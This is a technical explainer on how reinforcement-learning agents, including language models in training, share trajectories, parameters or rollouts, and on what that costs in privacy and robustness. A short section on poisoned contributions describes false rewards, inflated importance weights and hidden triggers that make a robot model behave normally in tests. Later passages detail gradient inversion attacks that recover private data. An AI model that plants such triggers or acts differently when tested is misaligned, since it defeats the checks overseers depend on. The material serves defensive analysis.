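A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound set by ε fails. If δ is zero and an observer is initially 50% sure that a record is in the data, seeing the output can raise this to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 99.995% for ε = 10. Sharma and colleagues cite a guideline that accepts values up to 10 in machine learning. An ε of 10 still limits the influence of each record, but its worst-case guarantee is very weak.

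Sharing raw trajectories cannot satisfy differential privacy. If agent A sends its record to agent B unchanged, a different record always produces a different message, so no useful ε exists. The guarantee can cover only outputs computed from the records with added randomness, such as a policy, a set of noisy counts or synthetic data.

### Transition, trajectory or agent

A claim of differential privacy is incomplete without the unit it protects. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of two units. A doctor who records one insulin adjustment for a patient contributes a transition, while a driver who records a trip from home to work contributes a whole trajectory. Sharma and colleagues protect everything that one expert contributes, which for a fleet of robots would be all of one agent's trajectories.

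A guarantee for one unit weakens when an observer asks about a larger one. Changing k records can multiply the probability of an output by e^ε up to k times, so ε grows to kε. The following table starts from a strong guarantee of ε = 0.1 per transition, with δ = 0:

| What the observer asks about | Transitions | ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transition | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
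| A tenth of a trajectory | 10 | 1 | 73.1% |
| A 100-step trajectory | 100 | 10 | 99.995% |
| An agent with 50 such trajectories | 5,000 | 500 | Practically 100% |

The allowance δ also grows. If it is one in a million per transition, it can reach δ × (e¹⁰ − 1) / (e^0.1 − 1), or about 0.21, for the 100-step trajectory. These are upper bounds, and the actual leakage may be much smaller, but the attacks on whole trajectories show that evidence accumulates over many steps. To guarantee ε = 1 for a 100-step trajectory this way, each transition would need ε = 0.01.

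*PrivORL* shows what the larger unit costs in practice. It produces synthetic data that the owner can share instead of real records:

1. Train a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into data, on public data from similar tasks.
2. Fine-tune it on the private data, limiting the size of each protected unit's gradient and adding random noise. This standard technique is called DP-SGD.
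3. Generate synthetic transitions or trajectories and share them.

To protect whole trajectories, Gong and colleagues cut each one into fragments and combine the gradients from all its fragments before adding noise. Anyone can then train on the synthetic data without weakening the guarantee, because further processing of a private output reveals nothing more about the original records. On three simulated mazes, agents earned these average returns, on a scale from 0 to 100:

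| Training data | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, protecting each transition | 51.9 | 69.3 |
| Synthetic, protecting each trajectory | 30.2 | 41.8 |
| Real data, no protection | 78.6 | 78.6 |

At ε = 10, protecting individual transitions reduced the return by 12%, and protecting whole trajectories reduced it by 47%. The unit of protection explains only part of this difference, because the two versions also use different generators and produce different amounts of data. An agent that receives synthetic transitions can use them for Q-learning but can't compute exact importance weights, because the transitions come from a generator rather than a policy with known action probabilities.

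*Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) protects whole trajectories during training itself, using a practical algorithm similar to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

### Central and local privacy

Privacy also depends on who adds the noise. Under central privacy, a trusted server collects the real trajectories and adds noise to whatever it computes from them. Under local privacy, each agent adds noise before sending anything, so it doesn't have to trust the server.

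In the central case, reinforcement learning needs a weaker definition of privacy than usual. Suppose a system recommends treatments and each patient contributes one trajectory. Ordinary differential privacy would cover the treatments recommended to a patient, so they could hardly depend on that patient's condition. He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, explain that researchers therefore use joint differential privacy, which leaves out the actions recommended to the protected patient. The final policy and everyone else's recommendations must still be almost the same if that patient's data changes.

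*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) presents the first such algorithm with a proven limit on regret, or lost reward. The algorithm records how often each action was taken in each state, how often each next state followed and how much reward was earned, then plans using noisy versions of these totals. Its privacy guarantee must hold even if all the other users work together. Adding the same random number to every published total would not meet this requirement, because the users just before and after A could subtract one total from the other to cancel the noise and recover A's contribution. The algorithm uses a counting method that draws new noise as the data grows, with an error that increases only with a power of log T, where T is the number of episodes.

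One trajectory changes only a few of the many counters. Each counter therefore gets a privacy budget of ε/(3H), where H is the number of steps per episode, instead of a much smaller budget based on the total number of counters. For H = 100 and ε = 1, each counter's budget is 1/300.

In the local version by Garcelon and colleagues, each user runs the policy on real data and sends back noisy counts. The method doesn't add noise to every observation in the trajectory, because the sequence would then no longer follow the rules of the environment and learning might fail. A robot with 100 positions and five actions would report 51,000 counts, or about 200 kB at four bytes each, while a 500-step record of positions, actions and rewards would take only about 6 kB. The method also needs a small number of distinct states, so it doesn't work with camera images.

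Leaving out logarithmic factors, the results for S states and A actions are:

| Bound on total regret | Central privacy | Local privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved by the algorithm | H²√(SAT) + S²AH³/ε | H³S²A√T/ε |
| Unavoidable in the hardest environments | √(HSAT) + SAH/ε | H√(SAT) / min(e^ε − 1, 1) |

Central privacy adds regret that hardly grows with the number of episodes, so the addition becomes negligible in a long run. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2021) obtains the same kind of result for algorithms that improve a policy directly. With local privacy, the whole regret scales with 1/ε, so the relative increase remains however long the run is.

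Suppose 200 of 10,000 trajectories contain a blocked aisle, and the builder wants to publish this number with differential privacy at ε = 1. A trusted server adds noise once, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is less than 1% of the count. If every robot instead adds such noise to its own report, the 10,000 errors partly cancel, but their sum still has a standard deviation of 1.4 × √10,000, or about 140, which is about 70% of the count.

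For ε = 0.1, the local lower bound is 9.5 times the bound without privacy. Average regret per episode falls with the square root of the number of episodes, so reaching the same average takes about 90 times as many episodes (9.5²). Pooling data from forty robots speeds up learning by a factor of at most about forty. Taken at face value, the bounds therefore imply that strong local privacy could slow learning more than sharing across the whole fleet speeds it up. Garcelon and colleagues ran a toy experiment with two states, two actions and two steps per episode. At ε = 0.2, total regret still appeared to grow almost linearly over 100 million episodes.

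In an intermediate arrangement, a trusted shuffler mixes everyone's messages so that the server can't tell who sent which. Garcelon and colleagues report that a central guarantee of ε then corresponds to a local guarantee of about ε + ln n, where n is the number of messages. With ε = 1 and 1,000 messages, the local value is 7.9, which is weak protection if the shuffler is dishonest.

These results are for problems small enough to list every state. He and Zhou proved the first bound for general value functions, such as neural networks, under central privacy. Their algorithm updates the policy only once per batch of episodes, because each update that uses a trajectory reveals a little more about it. The privacy term grows with T^(3/5), faster than the ordinary √T term. After a million episodes, T^(3/5) is about 4,000 and √T is 1,000, so the privacy term no longer becomes negligible in a long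 run, at least according to this upper bound. The algorithm also has to choose at random among all candidate value functions according to their scores, which looks impractical for a large network.

*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) addresses a related problem in which actions have no long-term consequences. Its privacy guarantee covers the complete record of released policies and predictions, rather than leaving out each user's own actions.

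### Protecting a whole expert

Protecting everything one agent contributed is even harder. Sharma and colleagues rely on many experts behaving alike. If thousands of experts would probably have taken the same first few actions, publishing those actions reveals little about any one of them.

For each of a limited number of trajectories, the algorithm computes the probability that each expert would have taken all the actions so far. It sums these probabilities, adds noise and compares the result with a noisy threshold. As long as the total stays above the threshold, the beginning of the trajectory is "stable", and the learner can train on it without further noise. The rest goes into an unstable dataset, on which the learner trains with DP-SGD. Each expert may contribute at most one transition to a batch, to limit its influence.

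The method assumes a finite number of actions. The algorithm must also be able to query every expert's policy for its action probabilities, not just read the recorded actions. Finally, every expert must give every action at least some minimum probability, so that one expert can't make an otherwise impossible trajectory possible.

Sharma and colleagues trained 3,000 experts for each of four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and treating HIV. They varied settings such as gravity, so the experts differed in skill. With ε = 10, the method came close to learning without privacy and clearly beat DP-SGD alone. For the arm and the HIV task, the stable data was enough by itself. When ε was 5 or less for the pole and the spacecraft, or 2.5 or less for the arm, the privacy budget was too small to find enough stable data, and the method fell back to DP-SGD.

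They set δ to 1 divided by the number of experts, which is lenient. A procedure that published all of one randomly chosen expert's data would satisfy a guarantee with that δ, even with ε = 0.

The method also needs far more agents than most fleets have. For forty robots with five actions and 500-step episodes, the paper's formula gives a threshold of at least 59 before noise, even when using the whole privacy budget of ε = 10 and δ = 1/40 to find stable data in a single trajectory. The forty probabilities can add up to at most 40, so even complete agreement would pass only by chance, because of the noise. The server also needs access to every robot's policy, so the method protects owners from people who see the final policy but not from the server.

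### Computing on hidden data

Secure computation removes the need for a trusted server by letting several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. For example, three firms whose robots found an aisle blocked 12, 7 and 5 times could compute the total, 24, without revealing their individual counts.

1. Each firm splits its count into three random numbers that add up to the count when one ignores everything but the last two digits. The first firm might split 12 into 45, 80 and 87, which add up to 212.
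2. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the others. Any one or two of these numbers look random.
3. Each firm adds up the three numbers it now holds and publishes the sum.
4. The last two digits of the total of these sums give the answer, 24.

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright, 2008) applied this idea to agents that keep their states, actions and rewards private. The agents use encryption to learn the policy they would have learned from the pooled data. Pan and colleagues note that this protects each agent's knowledge from the other agents, which is a different problem from limiting what a trained policy reveals.

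Hiding the inputs doesn't change the result, which can still reveal information about them. The first firm can subtract its own 12 from the total of 24 and learn that the other two have 12 between them. If two firms cooperate, they can work out the third firm's count exactly. Similarly, a policy trained on encrypted trajectories would reveal a floor plan as easily as one trained on readable ones. The firms can therefore combine the two techniques by using secure computation to add noise to the total before anyone sees it. This would give them roughly the accuracy of central privacy without a server that reads their data, but it would require much more computation and communication. Encrypted arithmetic is practical for sums and small tables of values, but repeating it for every update of a large network would require far more resources.

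### When unusual records identify their source

Methods that save bandwidth tend to send the records that are hardest to protect. Selection by TD error favours surprising transitions, which may be ones that could have come from only one sender. If only one firm stores frozen goods, any record of a robot slipping on ice must come from that firm, even without a name attached. Sharma and colleagues' stable data, by contrast, contains only what many experts would have done. They acknowledge that if one expert differs from the rest and earns a very high reward, learning from that expert conflicts with protecting its privacy.

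The selection also leaks information. When an event triggers a message, an observer can tell that something unusual happened at that moment, even if the message is encrypted. To hide this, a robot could send messages of equal size on a fixed schedule and fill the empty ones with random data, but this gives up much of the bandwidth that the trigger saved.

Selecting records at random strengthens the privacy guarantee. If a differentially private procedure with ε = 1 uses each record with a probability of 0.1, ε falls to ln(1 + 0.1 × (e − 1)), or about 0.16, because an observer can't be sure that a given record was used. Selecting by TD error brings no such improvement, since the most unusual record is certain to be included. A builder who needs a formal guarantee may therefore have to accept less useful data.

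### Poisoned contributions

A malicious peer can send false records to make other agents learn badly, an attack called poisoning. In the warehouse, a rival's robot could report a reward of 1 for driving into a dead end. Peng and colleagues mention earlier attacks that planted a hidden trigger in a robot model, so that the robot behaved almost normally in tests and went wrong only when the trigger appeared.

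Several methods for sharing experience would make it easier for an attacker to influence a receiver with false records. A false reward produces a large TD error, so a receiver with prioritised replay will train on that transition more often. An attacker can also misreport the action probability. If B would take the reported action with probability 0.3 and the attacker claims to have taken it with probability 0.01, the importance weight is 30, so the false transition counts as much as thirty ordinary ones. Truncating the weights at 1, as V-trace does, prevents this inflation but doesn't remove the false record.

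B can check readable records by recomputing their rewards, replaying a sample in a simulator or comparing them with its own experience of the same aisle. Privacy measures make these checks harder. With secure computation, nobody sees the individual inputs, so one firm could enter a false count and change the total unnoticed. A firm can prove cryptographically that a hidden number lies within a permitted range, but not that the number is true. With local privacy, noise can make even an honest robot report −37 visits to an aisle, so an impossible count is no longer evidence of cheating.

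Differential privacy can also limit the damage from poisoning, because it limits the influence of every record, including false ones. With a guarantee of ε = 1 per agent and a negligible δ, one malicious robot can make any given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 per transition is much weaker, because for a robot that sends 500 false transitions the limit rises to a factor of e⁵⁰. The guarantee should therefore cover the whole agent, to protect against poisoning as well as for privacy.

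## Exchanging parameters, values or advice instead of trajectories

Robot A can train on its own record and send B the result instead of the record. The result may take less bandwidth to send and is harder for a rival to read. The message can contain network parameters, gradients, value estimates or advice on single situations. In the table, P is the number of parameters in the network.

| A sends | B can learn | Message size | What the robots must have in common |
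|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | A's whole policy or value function | P numbers, however much experience A has | Network design and, for averaging, the starting parameters |
| Gradients | How A's latest data would change the network | P numbers per update | Network design and current parameters |
| Value estimates | How good A thinks a situation or action is | One number per situation and action | Rewards, discount factor, meaning of states and actions |
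| Advice | What A would do in one situation | One observation out, one action back | Meaning of observations and actions |

B can copy A's parameters, but this overwrites what B had learned. Averaging the two networks preserves some of what each has learned, provided each parameter has the same role in both. If A's first hidden unit responds to shelves and its second to walls, while B's do the reverse, both units in the averaged network respond half to shelves and half to walls. Agents that average their networks therefore usually start from the same parameters and synchronise before their parameters diverge too far.

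Sharing gradients avoids this problem because every agent computes them for the same current network. The agents average their gradients and apply the same update, so their networks stay identical. In on-policy learning, A's data therefore comes from the same policy that B is training and needs no importance weights. However, the agents have to communicate at every update.

Agents can exchange value estimates even if their networks differ. If A estimates the value of an observation o′ as Vᴬ(o′), B can use r + γVᴬ(o′) as its learning target. But B can't tell from the estimate alone whether A has seen the situation many times or never.

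### Advice on a single situation

B can also ask A for advice. At an unfamiliar junction, B sends A its observation, and A replies with the action it would take. In Pursuit, at one byte per value, the observation takes 147 bytes and the reply takes one, so the exchange is about half the size of a transition. B then takes the action and records what happens, so it learns from data produced by its own wheels and its own reward function.

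Advice can still leave errors uncorrected. If A always advises turning left, B never turns right and so never corrects its overestimate of that action's value. B should therefore request advice on only some of its decisions, for example when its best two actions have almost equal values. Capping the number of requests also limits traffic.

When B asks A for advice, it has to wait for the reply before acting, whereas a shared transition can arrive late without much harm. Asking also reveals B's observations to A, and A's answers gradually reveal A's policy.

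### Federated Q-learning step by step

Federated learning trains a common model on data that stays with its owners. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analysed a version for agents that store a separate value for every state and action:

1. A server sends every agent the same table of Q-values.
2. Each agent acts for τ steps. After each step, it moves the entry for the state and action it has just experienced a fraction η of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
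3. Each agent sends its table to the server.
4. The server averages the tables entry by entry and sends the result to everyone.
5. The agents repeat this from step 2.

With K agents, and leaving out logarithmic factors and a start-up cost, the number of samples each agent needs for an error of at most ε is proportional to:

C / (K × μ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

Here μ measures how well the group covers the environment. It is the agents' average visit frequency for the state-action pair they visit least. This analysis requires only that at least one agent visits each pair, so A can cover the left aisles and B the right ones, whereas an earlier analysis required every agent to visit every pair. If C stays the same, doubling the number of agents halves the samples each agent needs.

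C measures how much the agents' behaviour policies differ in how often they visit each state-action pair. Woo and colleagues divide each agent's visiting frequency for each pair by the group's average for that pair, and C is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 if all agents have the same visiting frequencies. If only A enters one of the aisles, A's frequency there is four times the average of the four robots, so C is 4 and cancels the fourfold speedup.

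Suppose the correct value of an action in that aisle is 1, all tables start at 0, and A tries the action ten times with η = 0.2. A's estimate rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. The other three robots still have 0, so the average is only 0.22.

Woo and colleagues' remedy, importance averaging, weights each agent's entry in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of times that agent has visited the entry since the last round. A's weight is then 9.3 against 1 for each of the others, and the average rises to 0.68. The weighting removes C from the bound, so the sample requirement matches that of one learner with everyone's trajectories, up to a start-up term and logarithmic factors. It also doubles the traffic, because agents must send their visit counts.

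The test environment had two states and twenty actions. Each of twenty agents repeated a single action, so it saw only two of the forty state-action pairs. Equal averaging and importance averaging both found the right values, but equal averaging took much longer. As the gap between rounds grew, equal averaging got worse, while importance averaging improved up to a gap of 50 steps and then declined.

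These agents follow fixed behaviour policies in separate copies of the environment, so they don't act on what they learn or get in each other's way as the warehouse robots do. The proof also guarantees a gain over a single learner only if K exceeds about 1/(1 − γ), or 100 agents at γ = 0.99, because the federated bound contains (1 − γ)⁵ and the best known bound for ordinary Q-learning with one agent contains (1 − γ)⁴. This comparison therefore doesn't prove that forty robots would learn faster together, though they may well do so.

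### How rarely agents can communicate

Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, studied how little agents can communicate and still benefit from one another. They proved that algorithms that average Q-tables from time to time need on the order of 1/(1 − γ) communication rounds, up to logarithmic factors, to get any speedup. At γ = 0.99, this is about 100 rounds.

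Robots can reduce the bias caused by the maximum in the Q-learning target by averaging their value estimates before taking the maximum. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each robot's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The larger of a robot's two estimates is then 0.56σ on average, so the robot overvalues the situation. If four robots each take their own maximum and then average the results, the bias is still 0.56σ. If they average their estimates first, the standard deviation of the errors halves, and the bias falls to 0.28σ.

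Between rounds, each robot updates its table using the maximum of its own noisy estimates, which introduces bias. Averaging the tables afterwards reduces the noise but cannot remove a bias that all the robots share. Salgia and Chi constructed an environment where this bias dominates if rounds are too rare. The error then shrinks no faster than about 1/√N, where N is the number of samples per agent for each state-action pair, however many agents take part. Agents that only evaluate a fixed policy take no maximum and need only one round.

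A builder can't use the figure of 100 as the number of rounds a particular fleet needs, because the exact bound is c / ((1 − γ) log² N) and the constant c is unspecified. For a million samples, log² N is about 191, so the bound is roughly half of c. The bound does show that agents that plan ten times as far ahead need about ten times as many rounds.

Salgia and Chi's own algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, matches the bound by making fewer but more accurate updates:

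1. At the start of an epoch, all agents use a large sample to estimate the learning targets for the current table, and the server averages their estimates.
2. Each agent computes one update from a batch of new samples, which it uses only to estimate how the targets have changed since the start of the epoch.
3. Each agent randomly rounds its update to a small number of bits, in a way that is correct on average, and sends it to the server, which averages the updates.
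4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2 / (η(1 − γ)) times, which halves the error bound, and then start a new epoch.

Because the agents average after every update, no separate bias builds up between rounds. For γ = 0.99, a target error of 0.1 and a step size close to 1, the published settings give 11 epochs of about 200 updates, or roughly 2,200 rounds. In simulations with 5 to 25 agents, the samples needed per agent fell in proportion to the number of agents, while each agent's communication stayed the same. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lower bound as tight because of this algorithm. For agents that maximise their average reward per step, *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) also proves a linear speedup with a number of rounds that doesn't depend on the number of agents.

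With plain averaging, one robot that reports a value of a million can ruin an entry for everyone. In *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), each agent estimates the transition probabilities from its own data and sends the server learning targets computed from them. The server divides the agents into groups, averages the reports within each group and takes the median of the group averages. If a fraction f of M agents is malicious and each agent has T samples, the error bound is proportional to 1/√(MT) + √f/√T. With four malicious robots among forty, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 0.47 times the bound for a robot on its own. The number of communication rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of agents and samples. Like Fed-DVR-Q, the method assumes a simulator that can return a next state for any state and action.

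### When the environments differ

Woo and colleagues' agents behave differently in the same environment. Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, studied agents whose environments respond differently to the same action. They proved that the speedup remains linear if the number of agents times the number of extra local steps between rounds stays below a threshold. The threshold falls as the environments differ more and rises as the permitted error shrinks. Above the threshold, adding agents no longer reduces the number of samples each agent needs, and a longer gap between rounds increases that number.

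Their proof uses two states and a single action. In half of the environments the agent always stays in its current state, and in the other half it always switches. Suppose the first state gives a reward of 1 per step, the second gives nothing, and γ = 0.99. If agents learn for a long time before averaging their values, those that stay value the two states at 100 and 0, while those that switch value them at 50.3 and 49.7. The averages are 75.1 and 24.9. But the algorithm is meant to find the values for the average environment, where the next state is random, and those are 50.5 and 49.5.

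Frequent averaging keeps the tables from drifting towards these separate solutions. Wang and colleagues show that, with constant step sizes, the error in such cases cannot fall faster than in proportion to E / ((1 − γ)T), where E is the number of steps between rounds and T is the total number of steps. Doubling E can therefore double the training time. In their experiments with twenty randomly generated mazes, the error fell quickly, then rose again and levelled off. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which analyses an on-policy relative of Q-learning, also finds that the speedup is conditional. When environments differ, the number of rounds needed to reach error ε grows as a power of 1/ε instead of logarithmically.

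Even perfect averaging gives each robot the values for an average warehouse, which may not match any real one. Pooled trajectories have the same problem, so the swap test for valid data matters for both. But B can reject trajectories from a warehouse with different floors, which it can't do with an averaged table because the table no longer shows which robot contributed what.

### Comparing message sizes

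Pursuit has 147 input values and five actions, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 13,957 parameters and takes up 56 kB at four bytes per parameter. The table compares sending this network every thousand steps with sending a tenth of the transitions, at one byte per observation value. The second column assumes forty robots with 100 kB camera images and a network of two million parameters.

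| Traffic per thousand steps | Pursuit, eight agents | Cameras, forty robots |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sends its network | 56 kB | 8 MB |
| Each agent broadcasts selected transitions | 30 kB | 20 MB |
| Each agent receives the averaged network | 56 kB | 8 MB |
| Each agent receives selected transitions | 209 kB | 780 MB |

For the sender, which option uses less bandwidth depends on β. In Pursuit, sending transitions uses less than sending parameters as long as the agent sends less than 19% of its transitions, and with cameras the limit is 4%. The receiver handles far less data if it gets the averaged network, because the network's size doesn't depend on the number of agents. This is a good reason to exchange parameters in a large fleet whose robots have little storage or slow receivers.

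However, two methods that send the same amount of data may not learn equally well. The bounds for federated Q-learning apply to the tabular case, and none of them shows that a neural network can train for a thousand steps between communication rounds. Agents can also reuse a shared transition for some time, whereas each averaged network replaces the previous one.

### Are parameters private?

Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, describe agents that exchange the parameters of their critics, actors or both. They write that such summaries allow cooperation "without leaking privacy". Salgia and Chi more cautiously say only that the privacy risks are lower.

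In federated Q-learning, the tables that robots return can reveal their experience. A robot changes only the entries for states and actions it has experienced, so the server can compare the returned table with the one it sent out and see which aisles the robot visited. If the robot visited an entry once, the server can also use the old and new values and the step size to calculate the learning target, which is the reward at the end of an episode. With importance averaging, the robot reports its visit counts directly.

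Gradients of a neural network can also reveal the data they were computed from. For one transition, the gradient for each weight of a first-layer neuron is an input value times the neuron's error term, and the gradient for its bias is the error term alone. If the observation is (0.2, 0.9) and the error term is 0.5, the agent sends 0.10, 0.45 and 0.5. The receiver can recover the observation by dividing the first two numbers by the third.

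This division no longer works when the agent averages the gradients of several transitions, so attackers search for data that would produce the same gradient. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) describes an attack that starts with a random transition, computes its gradient for the value network and adjusts the transition until its gradient matches the one the agent shared. Different transitions can give the same gradient, because a higher reward and a less valuable next state can cancel out in the TD error. The attack therefore also penalises unusual states, impossible rewards and next states that are unlikely under a learned model of the environment. It assumes that the attacker already has 0.3% of the training data.

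For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack recovered states with a mean squared error of about 0.000001 from single transitions and about 0.0003 from batches of ten. For the Atari game Pong, it often recovered only noise from batches of more than three. Adding noise to the gradients protected the data but damaged learning. Raising the noise variance from 0.00001 to 0.01 reduced the share of Hopper's actions that the attack recovered from 81% to 10%, but it also reduced the policy's return from 95.5 to 35.

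*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack on navigation agents that send a separate gradient for every step. The actions are easy to recover from the signs of the gradient's entries. If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent takes the second, the policy gradient is proportional to (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and the entry with a different sign identifies the action. In simulated homes new to the attack, it recovered every action, and its reconstructed camera images had a mean squared error of 0.014 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attack did better with longer sequences because consecutive images show much the same room. A smaller version had an image error of 0.055 with a single gradient, about four times its error with eight.

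Deleting 90% of the gradient entries hardly affected the attack on agents trained with PPO. With private training (DP-SGD), the attack recovered about 20% of actions, no better than guessing among five. The experiment did not measure how well the agents would still learn to navigate or retrain the attack on protected gradients.

A server that receives one averaged update per thousand steps has much less information than these attackers had. But the protection is hard to quantify because attacks keep improving. *SOMP* (2026) attacks language models trained on long texts in large batches, where earlier methods did worst. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovered over 70% of the words in private texts from gradients with a level of added noise that had defeated the strongest earlier attack. Leakage can also accumulate over many rounds (*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient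 Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, 2026).

Other summaries can also leak private information. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) considers medical agents that share only the sequence of tools and queries they used. A query to a rare-disease database can reveal a diagnosis without naming the patient. Anyone who receives a trained network can also run the attacks on finished policies against it as often as they like.

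Sending parameters instead of raw trajectories makes private data harder to read but does not by itself keep it private. The main advantage is that developers can add stronger protection. Agents can use secure computation so that the server can read only the sum of their updates, and they can add enough noise for a differential privacy guarantee.

### One network, one role

Exchanging parameters also tends to make the agents identical. All the robots have the same network after each round of federated averaging, and robots that share a single network always do. Two robots with the same network and the same observation choose each action with the same probability.

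Suppose robots A and B share a policy network and meet at a narrow doorway, where each sees a robot opposite it. They get through only if one moves and the other waits. Because their observations are the same, each independently moves with the same probability p, so exactly one moves with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. With separate networks, A can learn always to move and B always to wait, and they succeed every time. More training data can't raise the shared network's limit, because the network has no input that distinguishes the two robots.

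As with any shared network, it can help to add the robot's number to the observation, or to average only among robots that do the same job. Robots can also exchange critics and keep separate actors, but an ordinary critic estimates how well its own robot's policy will do, so the average of A's and B's critics may be wrong for both once their policies differ.

Identical policies do no harm when every robot should act alike. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which agents with fully shared parameters were competitive in four test environments. When robots need different roles, exchanging trajectories lets them keep separate networks and learn from one another's successes without having to act alike. Shared Experience Actor-Critic outperformed its shared-network baseline this way.

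## Sharing rollouts between language models in training

Language models can also learn from one another's trajectories. The observation is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the trajectory, or rollout, is the prompt with the complete answer. Some of the robots' problems don't arise here, because two models that answer the same question don't get in each other's way, and a correct answer is correct whichever model wrote it. But the models' policies still differ, and models from different families split text into different tokens.

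### One prompt and eight answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running tests on code. A correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). As Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, explain, GRPO needs no value function because it compares several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of an answer with reward r is:

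A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The model then minimises:

GRPO loss = −average of min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) + β × KL

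Here w is a token's importance weight, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. Clipping w to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 limits how far one batch can move the model. The KL term, which some later versions of the method omit, penalises drifting from a reference model.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from these answers, though they took as much computation as any others. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong for 0.95⁸, or 66%, of prompts.

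Adding one correct answer from a peer gives the nine answers a mean reward of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The peer's answer therefore has an advantage of 2.83, and each failure has an advantage of −0.35. The model now has an example of a solution to learn from, much as robot B does when it receives A's first delivery.

### SAPO

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), a method from the company Gensyn for training many models on separate computers. In each round, every computer, or node, does the following:

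1. It draws some questions and writes several answers to each.
2. It broadcasts some or all of the questions with its answers, the reference answers and instructions for checking them.
3. It builds a training set from its own questions and some that other nodes sent.
4. It computes the rewards itself and updates its model, for example with GRPO.

SAPO nodes exchange whole groups of answers, so the receiver trains on another question and all of a peer's answers to it. Unlike in the nine-answer example, a peer's successful answer isn't added to the receiver's own failed group. Nodes send only text, and the receiver computes token probabilities as if its own model had written the answers, even if that model was unlikely to write them. SAPO therefore doesn't correct for the difference between the sender's and receiver's policies.

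In the main experiment, eight copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters each trained for 2,000 rounds on generated puzzles in areas such as arithmetic, logic and calendar dates. Each model trained on eight questions per round, with eight answers to each. Amico and colleagues varied how many of the eight questions came from peers:

| Own / borrowed questions | Answers each model wrote per round | Total reward | Change |
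|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 64 | 561.79 | |
| 6 / 2 | 48 | 854.43 | +52% |
| 4 / 4 | 32 | 1,093.31 | +95% |
| 2 / 6 | 16 | 945.87 | +68% |

The total is the sum of rewards over all models and rounds, so it reflects both how early the models improved and how good they became. When the models took half their questions from each other, they nearly doubled the total while writing half as many answers.

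However, part of the gain may come from a filter that only the sharing models used. Before choosing which questions to borrow, each model discarded those with zero advantage, where all eight answers had earned the same reward. At a 5% success rate, only about a third of questions give any signal, so a model without sharing would train on about 2.7 useful questions per round, while one that borrows four filtered questions would train on about 5.3. A fairer baseline would let a model without sharing write extra answers and discard its own groups with zero advantage, though this would take more computation.

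The filter might also raise the score even if no model improves. In SAPO's algorithm, a model computes rewards over its whole training set, including borrowed answers. If the reported totals use those rewards, removing groups in which every answer is wrong raises the totals. Testing each model on new questions would avoid this problem.

The models picked up the answer format, among other things, from each other's rollouts. Amico and colleagues gave an extra reward for correct formatting in early experiments, but dropped it because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately. This is useful, but a short instruction or a few examples might teach the format with fewer resources than a swarm.

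### Oscillations and the open trial

The more the models borrowed, the more their rewards oscillated. When six of every eight questions were borrowed, the models repeatedly learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that the answers of weaker models harmed stronger ones, and that the shared pool deteriorated because the models drew heavily from it and contributed little.

A rough calculation supports the second explanation. When each model writes answers to only two questions, the other seven contribute 14 questions per round. At a 5% success rate, fewer than five of these give a training signal, but each model needs six. When each model writes answers to four questions, the pool has about nine useful ones and each model needs only four. A larger swarm would reduce this shortage but not the other risk, which resembles the curse of diversity in robot and game-playing agents.

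Gensyn also ran an open trial in which thousands of volunteers trained models on their own hardware. After each round, a central judge gave each node one puzzle and scored its answer. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds, a count adjusted for the time nodes spent offline. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, which were stronger, did about equally well in the swarm and alone.

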